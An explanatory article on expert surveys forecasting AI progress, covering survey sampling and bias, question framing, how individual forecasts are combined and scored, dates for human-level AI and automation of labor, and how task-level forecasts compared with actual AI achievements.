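# Expert surveys on AI progress and on understanding AI reasoning, compared with what happened

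## How the surveys work and how a forecast is scored

In an expert survey on artificial intelligence (AI), researchers estimate when machines will be able to do certain things, how fast the field will advance and how well people will understand the resulting systems. Small surveys of this kind date from 2009. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked large numbers of published AI researchers nearly the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of experts who answer questions every month.

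Some of these forecasts have now come due and can be compared with what AI systems have done. Others can be only partly judged, because their wording is open to interpretation or because most of the period they cover is still ahead. The main survey question about AI reasoning is whether users of AI systems in 2028 will be able to know a system's true reasons for a choice, so it can't be scored before then.

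A result such as "50% by 2047" depends on whom the researchers asked, how they worded the question and how they combined the answers. Different choices would have changed the year, in some cases by decades.

### The surveys and their samples

AI Impacts calls its series the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The organisers collect the names of people who published at leading AI venues in the previous year, search for their e-mail addresses and write to each person individually. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the organisers added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. Almost all the questions have stayed the same from wave to wave, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

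| Wave | Authors invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | above 15% |
| June–August 2022 | a random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 2023 authors at the same six venues | 1,580 analysed | 10% |

The respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 wave only in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers sent 19,874 invitations for that wave and received 2,052 replies; 1,580 remained after they removed people they had invited by mistake.

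*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the peer-reviewed account of the 2022 and 2023 waves. In 2023 the team gathered about 21,800 names and found addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one group of researchers and nothing to another. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team then extended the offer to everyone. The questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes. To keep it that short, the team sent most questions to a random subset of respondents, so the number of answers behind any single result is smaller than the total number of respondents. About 250 people gave estimates for each task. The question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, drew 1,714 usable answers.

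The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same experts repeatedly, whereas AI Impacts draws a new sample for each wave of ESPAI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside members of the general public, on the capabilities, adoption and effects of AI. A shift between two ESPAI waves can come from people changing their minds or from different people answering, and a panel removes much of that ambiguity. However, experts who forecast every month may come to differ from colleagues who never forecast.

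Both designs can miss people. ESPAI is most likely to miss researchers at the frontier companies, which build the most capable models. Those companies have published less and less at the six venues, and Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 wave think their staff are probably under-represented as a result. Statistical weighting can correct for a group that rarely answers, but it can do little about researchers who were never on the mailing list because they published nothing. These researchers may also have seen unreleased systems, so their absence matters in a survey about how soon capabilities will arrive.

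### Low response rates and participation bias

In 2023, 85% of the researchers with working addresses did not reply. If their views differ from those of the people who answered, the results have a participation bias that a larger sample would not remove. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Other critics suspect that people who worry about AI are more eager to take part.

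Grace, who has led all four waves, answers such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similarly sized 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4% response rate. By comparison, 15% looks respectable for a mailing of that size, but these figures don't show whether the people who responded resemble those who didn't.

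Her stronger replies concern how people behaved once they had opened the questionnaire. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even the most skipped question, on when machines could take over the job of AI researcher, kept 90%. Grace then tries a worst case. Suppose that the 5% who dropped out were exactly the least worried people in the sample, and that the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the question on human extinction. The median answer would still be 5%. (The argument has less force for 2022, when only 73% finished.)

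Most people invited never opened the survey. With 85% of the views unknown, the true median could in principle lie almost anywhere, so any defence of the survey has to rest on how people came to take part. The invitation described the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", and did not mention risk. Some 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them left without answering anything, which limits how many could have been put off by the questions. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. When AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was again 5%.

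That last test is a good one, but it concerns risk. For forecasts of dates, the more relevant evidence is Grace and colleagues' comparison of 369 people who responded with 589 who did not, based on public information about them. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate, and people in Asia at 84%. Most of these traits showed no significant link with the date a person gave for HLMI. But the groups were small (between 53 and 63 people per quarter of the sample in the comparison by citations), so a difference of several years could go undetected.

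Forecasts did differ by region. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and they made up about 39% of those who answered the question. If they, too, replied at 84% of the base rate, their true share would be about 46%, and correcting for the shortfall would bring the overall date forward by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, or less than one year. This measured bias therefore makes the published date only slightly too late. The effect of the lower response from industry is harder to estimate, and it compounds the effect of frontier staff being absent from the mailing list.

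### Two formats for the same question

AI Impacts asks about timing in two formats and assigns each respondent to one at random. In the fixed-probabilities format, the respondent estimates how many years it will take until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the milestone has happened. In the fixed-years format, the respondent estimates the probability that the milestone will happen within each of three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last period is 40 years, a mistake in an early questionnaire that the organisers have kept so that the waves remain comparable.

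Either way, the respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and someone with settled beliefs should express the same beliefs in both formats. But in 2023, the group given the fixed-probabilities format put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, while the group given the fixed-years format put it 34 years away. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its content. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

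Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint version of the same paper, say they do not know which format is more accurate. They give the two equal weight, which puts the combined date at 2047, 24 years after the survey. That date may not match anyone's actual view, since it lies between two answers that differ by a factor of two. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moves the date by decades more.

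Framing effects can be far larger among people who lack practice with probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events. Framing probably affects AI researchers less, but the 17-year gap between the two question formats is still larger than the 13-year shift in the combined HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

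The change from 2022 to 2023 is nevertheless easier to trust than either year's figure. AI Impacts used the same mix of question formats in both years, so the formats' effects should largely cancel when the two surveys are compared. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

### From three answers to one curve

Answers in the two formats sit at different points. One person has named the year for a 50% chance, another has named the chance for year 20, and the two cannot simply go into one average. The analysts therefore draw a smooth curve through each person's three points, from which they can read a probability for any year. They use the cumulative curve of the gamma distribution, which starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers fix it, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. When *k* is 2, the probability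 that the milestone has arrived within *t* years is

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) · e^(−t/θ)

Two numbers cannot in general satisfy three points exactly, so the analysts accept a close fit.

Anna and Boris are two invented respondents. Anna gets the fixed-probabilities format and answers 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 23 years for 90%. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 6 comes within one percentage point of all her answers. Boris gets the fixed-years format and answers 5% within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 40% within 40. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 29 fits his answers equally well and puts his 50% date 49 years away, a figure he never gave. The aggregate forecast is the average of the two curves, year by year.

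| Years from the survey | Anna | Boris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 27% |
| 20 | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 40 | 99% | 40% | 70% |

So the aggregate 50% date is 20 years away. Averaging the two people's 50% dates instead would have given 29 years. The early part of the average curve comes almost entirely from Anna's answers. The curve reaches 10% in under 5 years, while Boris's own forecast takes more than 15 years to reach 10%. In real surveys too, a low aggregate probability for a near date often comes from a minority who expect the event soon, while most respondents put the probability near zero.

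The curves can also be combined by taking the median probability in each year instead of the mean. Suppose a third respondent, Clara, has a curve of the same shape that reaches 50% after about 100 years. The mean of the three curves then reaches 50% after 38 years. The median curve reaches 50% after 49 years, because Boris's probability is the middle one in every year.

Tom Adamczewski examined these choices in his 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI answers. He slightly preferred the median to the mean, but he considered the mean reasonable and was unsure which suits a survey like this one. He found the median convenient because it gives the same answer whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability, whereas the mean, as with Anna and Boris, does not. He also replaced the gamma curve with more flexible curves that pass through all three points,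 which changed the aggregate only a little. The choice of curve therefore matters little compared with the format of the question.

The analysts clean the answers before any fitting. They discard triples in which the probability falls over time, since an event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040. For the 2023 wave, they entered answers of "never" as 100 million years. Small changes to the cleaning and the code between waves moved the 2022 survey's HLMI date from 2059 to 2060, so both years appear in print.

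An average of many rough guesses can be more accurate than most of the guesses in it when their errors point in different directions. Averaging doesn't correct a mistaken assumption that the whole field shares. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that subject experts have often forecast poorly.

### Resolution and the Brier score

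Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to decide whether the event happened. Forecasters call this decision resolution, and it needs a stated rule. Resolution is easy when the question is what the best model will score on a named test at the end of a named year. It takes a lot more judgment for the median LEAP expert's prediction that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". Two fair-minded judges could disagree in 2040 about whether that came true.

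ESPAI's tasks fall between these. The organisers told respondents to call a task "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. A public demonstration therefore shows that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because laboratories may not have tried. This makes it easier to show that a forecast was too slow than that it was too fast.

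The choice of which forecasts to score can also bias the result. If a checker scores only the tasks that machines have already mastered, nearly all the surprises will be tasks mastered earlier than forecast, because tasks that are running late are left out. The checker can avoid this by fixing one date, reading every forecast curve at that date, and scoring all the tasks, whether or not machines have mastered them.

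The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happened and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it did not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a natural baseline to beat.

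Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they honestly believe, without exaggerating or hedging towards the middle. If an event's real chance is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

It is hard to judge a low forecast from one event. The 2023 ESPAI aggregate gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If 2027 ends without HLMI, that forecast will score an excellent 0.01 and a sceptic's forecast of 1% would score 0.0001, but these scores won't show who understood the matter better. The aggregate gave that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic gave it 99%, so the evidence would favour the sceptic by only 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1. It would therefore be a mistake to call the 10% forecast either right or wrong because HLMI hadn't arrived. If HLMI did arrive by then, the evidence would favour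 the 10% forecast over the sceptic's by 10 to 1.

A large set of forecasts is easier to judge than a single one. Suppose 100 independent events are each given a 10% chance. If the forecasts are sound, about 10 events should happen, and the number should usually fall between 4 and 16. Thirty would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. Zero would be strong evidence that they were too high, since sound forecasts would produce that result in only about one of 38,000 such sets. Twenty forecasts would provide a much weaker test, because there would be a 12% chance that none of the events happened even if 10% was exactly right.

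Average Brier scores distinguish forecasters in the same way, though not always by much. If 10 of the 100 events happen, the person who said 10% each time averages 0.090, the person who said 30% averages 0.130, and the person who said 1% averages 0.098. The person who said 1% underestimated the frequency tenfold, but scored only 0.008 worse than the person who said 10%. For rare events, it therefore helps to count how many happened as well as look at the score.

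This arithmetic assumes that the events are independent, but in AI they are often related. AI Impacts asked about 39 tasks in 2023, including writing a history essay, building a payment website and fine-tuning a language model. One advance in general-purpose language models could make several of them feasible in the same year. If ten tasks are achieved earlier than forecast for the same reason, that is closer to one surprise than to ten separate ones.

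## The date of human-level AI

ESPAI's best-known result is the year by which researchers see a 50% chance that machines can do everything people can do. AI Impacts asks for that year in two ways, one based on tasks and the other on jobs. Machines reach HLMI "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do the whole of each job better and at a lower cost than people.

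In both cases the organisers ask respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". FAOL would therefore have arrived if machines could do every job, even if governments barred them from half of those jobs.

| Wave | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
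| 2022 | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Most of these dates come from Grace and colleagues. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio's report on that wave. The 2016 date for FAOL appears in a prediction-market question, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, which cites an appendix to the 2023 paper.

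In 2016 the date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance was 45 years away. By the end of 2024 it was 18 years away, although only eight years had passed. Nearly all of the change came after the 2022 survey. The next survey followed fourteen months later, by AI Impacts' count, and in that time companies released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude. Between those two surveys, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation of labor (FAOL). Grace and colleagues tested the change in the FAOL date among respondents who had answered in the fixed-probabilities format, and found that so large a shift would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0052).

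All these dates are averages over people who disagree widely. The larger sample in 2023 made the average more precise, but the individual forecasts had not converged. The organisers asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". The forecasts were so scattered that some of these people probably didn't realise how unusual their own date was.

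### Why similar questions get dates decades apart

In all four waves, respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) more than half a century after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or very soon after it. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see which occupation they couldn't do.

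AI Impacts asked different people about HLMI and FAOL, so individual respondents weren't contradicting themselves. In 2023, 774 people answered about FAOL, fewer than half the number who answered about HLMI. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. The difference in their answers must therefore come from how the questions were worded or presented. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused it, and according to Portfolio, the team still had no clear explanation after the 2024 wave. They have suggested several possibilities, which the survey data help to narrow down.

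Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". People answering about FAOL could allow for a war or a collapse that halts research, which would lower their probabilities, but this can't account for most of the gap. In the 2023 aggregate, HLMI had a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so its chance by 2037 must have been around 30%. The FAOL aggregate for 2037 was only 10%. If the two questions described the same event and disruption explained the whole gap, respondents would have had to believe there was at least a two-in-three chance that a disaster would stop AI research within 14 years.

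The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. This is a sensible starting point because FAOL arrives only when the last occupation becomes automatable. Respondents to the HLMI question got no such prompt. They may have pictured typical tasks, although the definition covers "every task". If so, the HLMI date is earlier than their own views imply.

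Their forecasts for individual tasks lend this some support. In 2023 respondents put the 50% date for proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals 22 years away, and HLMI only 24 years away. HLMI can't arrive before AI can do the slowest task it requires, so these forecasts left only two years for AI to master everything harder than publishable mathematics. Respondents put solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics 27 years away, later than HLMI, though a problem no mathematician has solved is arguably not something "human workers" can do.

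Another suggestion is that "occupation" makes people think of manual work and "task" doesn't. If so, respondents should have named manual jobs as the last to be automated, but mostly they didn't. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Healthcare involves the most hands-on work of these, and the AI researchers named it less often than jobs that resembled their own.

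Finally, respondents may have ignored the instruction about adoption. The phrase "full automation of labor" suggests a world in which nobody works, and forecasting that means allowing for laws, unions, habits and the cost of replacing equipment. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, challenges the strictly literal reading. He asks whether respondents really expect machines that do everything better than people to sit unused for generations, including two generations in which AI does the AI research. He suspects that they assumed life would go on as normal. If they were thinking about adoption, a delay of decades would be much less strange, but the FAOL date would then be a forecast of adoption, which AI Impacts didn't ask for.

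AI Impacts could separate these explanations with a fairly simple experiment: ask some respondents about the four occupations before the HLMI question, and give others the FAOL question with the sentence about disruption added. If either change closed most of the gap, the cause would be clear.

Either 2042, the HLMI date, or 2098, the FAOL date, could be quoted as the researchers' date for human-level AI with nearly equal justification. The 56-year gap between them is almost three times the 19 years by which the HLMI date has moved since 2016. The gap has narrowed in years, but not in proportion. Measured from the date of each survey, FAOL was 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024.

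The early part of the forecast depends less on the wording, at least when the difference is measured in years. In 2023 the 10% dates were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. The direction of recent change also depends less on the wording than the dates do. In both 2023 and 2024, the HLMI and FAOL dates moved earlier.

### Testing a forecast before it falls due

Nobody can score a forecast for 2042 in 2026, but it is possible to check how forecasters have changed their minds along the way. People who use all the information they have can't know in advance which way their next revision will go on average. If they did, they would already have reason to make it. In symbols, if p₁ is today's probability and p₂ next year's, then

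p₁ = E(p₂)

where E(p₂) is the average of next year's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is today.

Dana, a hypothetical forecaster, gives HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. She knows that a laboratory will publish an important result next year. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the result will be impressive, which would raise her forecast to 70%, and a 75% chance that it will disappoint, which would lower it to 30%. Her expected forecast for next year is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, the same as today's. If it were 50%, her forecast today should already be 50%.

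Forecasters who update too slowly break this rule. If the evidence justifies moving a date ten years earlier and they move it only four, they still have to move it another six, so an observer who knows their habits can predict the direction of the next revision. A long series of revisions in one direction is therefore a warning sign of slow updating.

The rule concerns the average size of revisions, not how often they go each way, so this isn't proof. Dana expects to revise downwards three times out of four, which balances her rarer upward revision because that would be three times as large. If she faced three such results in a row, each with the same odds, she would have a 42% chance of revising downwards every time, even if she had done nothing wrong.

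A sound forecaster's 50% date should also move later as uneventful years pass. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2025 thinks HLMI is certain to arrive by the end of 2064 and equally likely in each of those 40 years. Her 50% date is the end of 2044. If ten years then pass without HLMI or other relevant news, only 30 possible years remain and her 50% date becomes the end of 2049. When a sound forecaster's date moves earlier, news must have more than offset this effect.

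The HLMI date moved one year earlier in 2022, 13 years earlier in 2023 and five years earlier in 2024. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, all three would be earlier one time in eight. That figure overstates the evidence, because the 2022 revision should count as no change. It was no larger than the change AI Impacts later made to the same result by cleaning the data differently. The remaining two revisions would both be earlier by chance one time in four. It would take five earlier revisions in a row to bring that chance down to one in 32.

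The 13-year revision doesn't by itself suggest slow updating. It followed an unusually eventful year, and a good forecaster makes a large revision after a large surprise. The five-year revision of 2024 gives more reason to suspect slow updating, because it would be expected if researchers had moved only part of the way in 2023. But that inference assumes the same people answered both surveys, and AI Impacts draws a fresh sample for each wave. If the newcomers had always expected HLMI sooner, the date would have moved even if nobody had updated slowly.

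The trend toward earlier dates is weaker over a longer period. Between 2016 and 2022 the FAOL date moved 26 years later. Before ESPAI began, Müller and Bostrom had found a median 50% date of around 2040–2050, with a 90% chance by 2075 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016; short version published in 2014). They defined high-level machine intelligence as only needing to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, which partly explains the early date. Still, the expert surveys available in 2022 showed dates moving both earlier and later, so there was little reason to predict that the next two revisions would both be earlier.

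Forecasts that have already come due give better evidence of slow updating. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI researchers had expected less than happened. Superforecasters, generalist forecasters with an accurate record on earlier questions, had underestimated progress even more. Todd had also underestimated it, though he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and Todd judged that they were not far off, since events they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If researchers are equally cautious in their long-range forecasts, the HLMI date should keep moving earlier. That inference is reasonable but far from certain, because progress that people can measure in 18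 months may be a poor guide to when AI will manage the last remaining tasks.

### The forecast for 2027

The aggregate forecast in the 2023 survey was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which is the nearest point on the curve that can be checked against what happened. In the 2022 survey, the forecast did not reach 10% until 2029.

Under this definition, a single task that people still do better or more cheaply is enough to rule out HLMI, and "every task" includes surgery and wiring a house. No machine had met that standard by December 2026, but *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic AI researcher, reports that it has become very hard to find concrete tasks that researchers are sure AI won't do any time soon. Some of them, when asked, say that AI will surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, and then carry on with their lives as before. The author recalls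 that academics used to be wary of such speculation, after earlier generations had damaged the field's reputation by promising too much, which makes their change of tone informative. But the change mainly concerns cognitive work, and being unable to name a task that people will always do better is a much weaker position than expecting AI to surpass people at every task within a year.

Researchers disagree about whether AI has already passed easier milestones. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. About two-thirds therefore thought that AGI already existed or would exist by 2031.

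Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. A system can meet this definition without doing every task, doing physical work or costing less than human labour. Even with this definition, 52.4% of the same researchers thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. The sample was small, and the poll can't show that researchers in general have brought their HLMI dates forward. It does show how much the answer depends on the definition, and that people may still be arguing at the end of 2027 over whether a milestone has been reached. ESPAI's wording is less open to such disputes than most, because HLMI requires every task and a single exception is enough to show that it hasn't arrived.

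### Experts and non-experts

Experts have a track record on particular AI systems, but not on the arrival of human-level AI, because it has not happened. The closest thing to a historical check is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), which examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions whose dates had already passed. Both groups most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

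Critics still use this finding against the surveys. When the 2023 results came out, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University said that such polls "don't have a good track record". In reporting this, Breezy Scroll added that research from 2012, evidently Armstrong and Sotala's, had found experts no more accurate than the public. That overstates the paper, which showed that the two groups' predictions were similar. The similarity is a good reason to doubt that expertise helped, but Armstrong and Sotala couldn't compare the accuracy of predictions whose dates hadn't arrived.

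The two groups do differ on nearer-term questions. According to Portfolio, members of the public expected less progress than LEAP's experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. The experts thought generative AI could assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The experts expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories. LEAP's experts also disagree among themselves. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them in 2025 gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%.

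The habit of predicting AI in 15 to 25 years is harder to dismiss, because the two latest HLMI dates fall within that range, at 24 years away in the 2023 wave and 18 in the 2024 wave. The FAOL dates lie far beyond it. Perhaps forecasters favor 20 years because it is close enough to matter but too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass them soon. However, a forecast that always stayed 20 years away would have moved later between 2016 and 2024, from 2036 to 2044, while ESPAI's HLMI date moved earlier, from 2061 to 2042.

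## Forecasts for specific tasks, from poker to publishable theorems

ESPAI's questions about single tasks are easier to check than those about human-level AI, because machines can already do some of the tasks. In 2016 the organisers asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as winning at poker, folding laundry and proving new theorems. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that, for 20 of the 32 tasks, the aggregate forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of success within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026.

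The organisers asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, with minor edits, and added seven more in 2023. The 2016 survey got far fewer answers per task (24 for StarCraft and 37 for poker, compared with about 250 per task in 2023), so a difference of a year or two between surveys may be noise.

### What "feasible" means

The survey defines a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could build a system for it within a year, whether or not one chooses to. A demonstration therefore comes later than the milestone that respondents were forecasting. If a laboratory takes eight months to build a poker program and shows it in October, the task was already feasible in February. Comparing forecasts with demonstrations makes AI progress look slightly slower than it was by the survey's definition.

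The definition matters more for tasks that large laboratories have little reason to attempt. In 2016 respondents thought AI would play new levels of the video game Angry Birds better than the best human players within three years, sooner than it would master poker. University teams enter an annual contest for such programs, but the largest laboratories have worked on other problems. If the contest's programs lose to people, that is only weak evidence about what a laboratory with thousands of times the budget could build.

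In the table below, "met" means a public system has satisfied the wording of the question, and "disputed" means the answer depends on how one reads a particular phrase. Grace and colleagues published most of the 2023 dates as a chart that runs from the earliest task to the latest. They printed dates for only a few tasks, but each printed date is also an upper limit for the tasks before it in the chart. The table shows these limits as "by 2028" or "by 2033". The 2022 dates, also in a chart, were on average one year later than the 2023 dates.

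| Task | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2023 | First credible demonstration | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | by 2028 | Pluribus, 2019 | Met |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video | 2022 | by 2028 | AlphaStar, 2019, without video | Disputed |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 | by 2028 | Codex, 2021 | Met |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2026 | by 2028 | GPT-4, 2023 | Met |
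| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | by 2033 | Songs on smaller charts, 2025 | Disputed |
| Fold laundry as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | by 2033 | Slower robots, 2024 | Not met |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | by 2033 | Honor's robot, 2026 | Met |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | by 2033 | AxiomProver, 2025 | Met |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 2045 | Single results, 2026 | Disputed |
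| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem | not asked | 2050 | Unit-distance conjecture, 2026 | Disputed |
| Build a payment-processing site | not asked | by 2028 | Coding agents, 2025 | Met |
| Fine-tune a language model | not asked | by 2028 | Coding agents, 2025 | Met |
| Write a machine-learning paper | not asked | 2042 | AI Scientist-v2, 2025 | Disputed |

### The high-school essay

Whether AI can do the essay task, and since when, depends on how two phrases are read. Different readings support dates several years apart, or the view that the matter is still open, although this looks like the easiest task to judge. Students have used chatbots for their homework since 2022, and few teachers doubt that the results can earn good marks.

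The organisers asked when AI could produce high-school history homework that would "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". Their example was a question about how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution. The aggregate 2016 forecast gave a 50% chance of AI doing this within 9.6 years, which the paper rounds to 2026.

GPT-4's exam results are good evidence that it could earn "high grades" for a history essay. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it reported a score of 5, the top grade, on the Advanced Placement exam in US history. American high-school students take this exam for university credit, and it includes essays, which OpenAI paid outside graders to mark. The exam is a very direct test for a history class, although the grade also reflects multiple-choice questions, at which language models do well. GPT-4 earned only a 2 on the equivalent exams in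 English language and English literature, so it did not get strong marks for writing in every subject.

The second phrase is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as a plagiarism detector. In 2016 a plagiarism detector was a program that compared a student's text with stored books, websites and earlier essays. A language model composes new sentences, so its essays normally pass that comparison. In April 2023 Turnitin, which sells the best-known plagiarism detector, added a tool that checks for signs of machine writing. If that tool counts as a plagiarism detector, an essay that earns top marks can still fail the check.

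It would also make the milestone reversible. A model that passed the detectors of 2023 might fail those of 2027, so a task AI had achieved could stop being achieved without any change in the model. A forecast of when a capability arrives can't sensibly depend on changes in detectors. The organisers' short name for the task, "Write high-grade, unique high school history essays without plagiarizing", also favours the older meaning, because it is about copying and not about who wrote the text.

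Even with AI detectors included, the forecast probably counts as "met", because "feasible" means that a leading laboratory could have produced a system that passed, and such a laboratory could have trained a model to evade detectors. This wouldn't have taken much effort in 2023. OpenAI's own detector caught only 26% of machine-written text in the company's tests, and OpenAI withdrew it that July.

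The best reading is therefore that AI met the essay task by March 2023, about three years before the 50% date. The date could be later under a stricter definition of "plagiarism" that requires essays no current detector can flag, but that is a disagreement about the definition rather than about what GPT-4 could do.

### Games, code and songs

The 2016 forecast for poker was close. In July 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 10,000 hands. Pluribus never played in the World Series of Poker, but the survey question was about playing "well enough to win" it. That wording is fair, because thousands of people enter the main event and even the best player would probably lose.

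How close the poker forecast was depends on how analysts combine the individual answers. Grace and colleagues' 2016 figure of 3.6 years points to around the end of 2019. Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who ran their own survey of machine-learning researchers in 2019, reanalysed the 2016 answers in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Their tables include a poker date of 2021.4, which would make respondents almost two years too cautious. For transcribing speech in a noisy room, Zhang and colleagues' own methods put the 2016 date at either 2024.3 or 2026.6, so the choice of method alone can produce an apparent error of two years.

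A small condition in the survey question prevents a clear verdict on the forecast for StarCraft II, a real-time war game. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players in October 2019, three years before the 50% date. However, the question was about beating the best players "at least 50% of the time, given a video of the screen". AlphaStar received structured data about the units in view instead of video, and its ranking doesn't show that it could beat the very best players. DeepMind then turned to other problems. It could perhaps have closed both gaps within a year, which would mean the task was feasible by 2020, but nobody has shown this. The 2016 respondents were also very unsure. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, the middle half of the combined forecast for StarCraft runs from 2020.5 to 2027.2.

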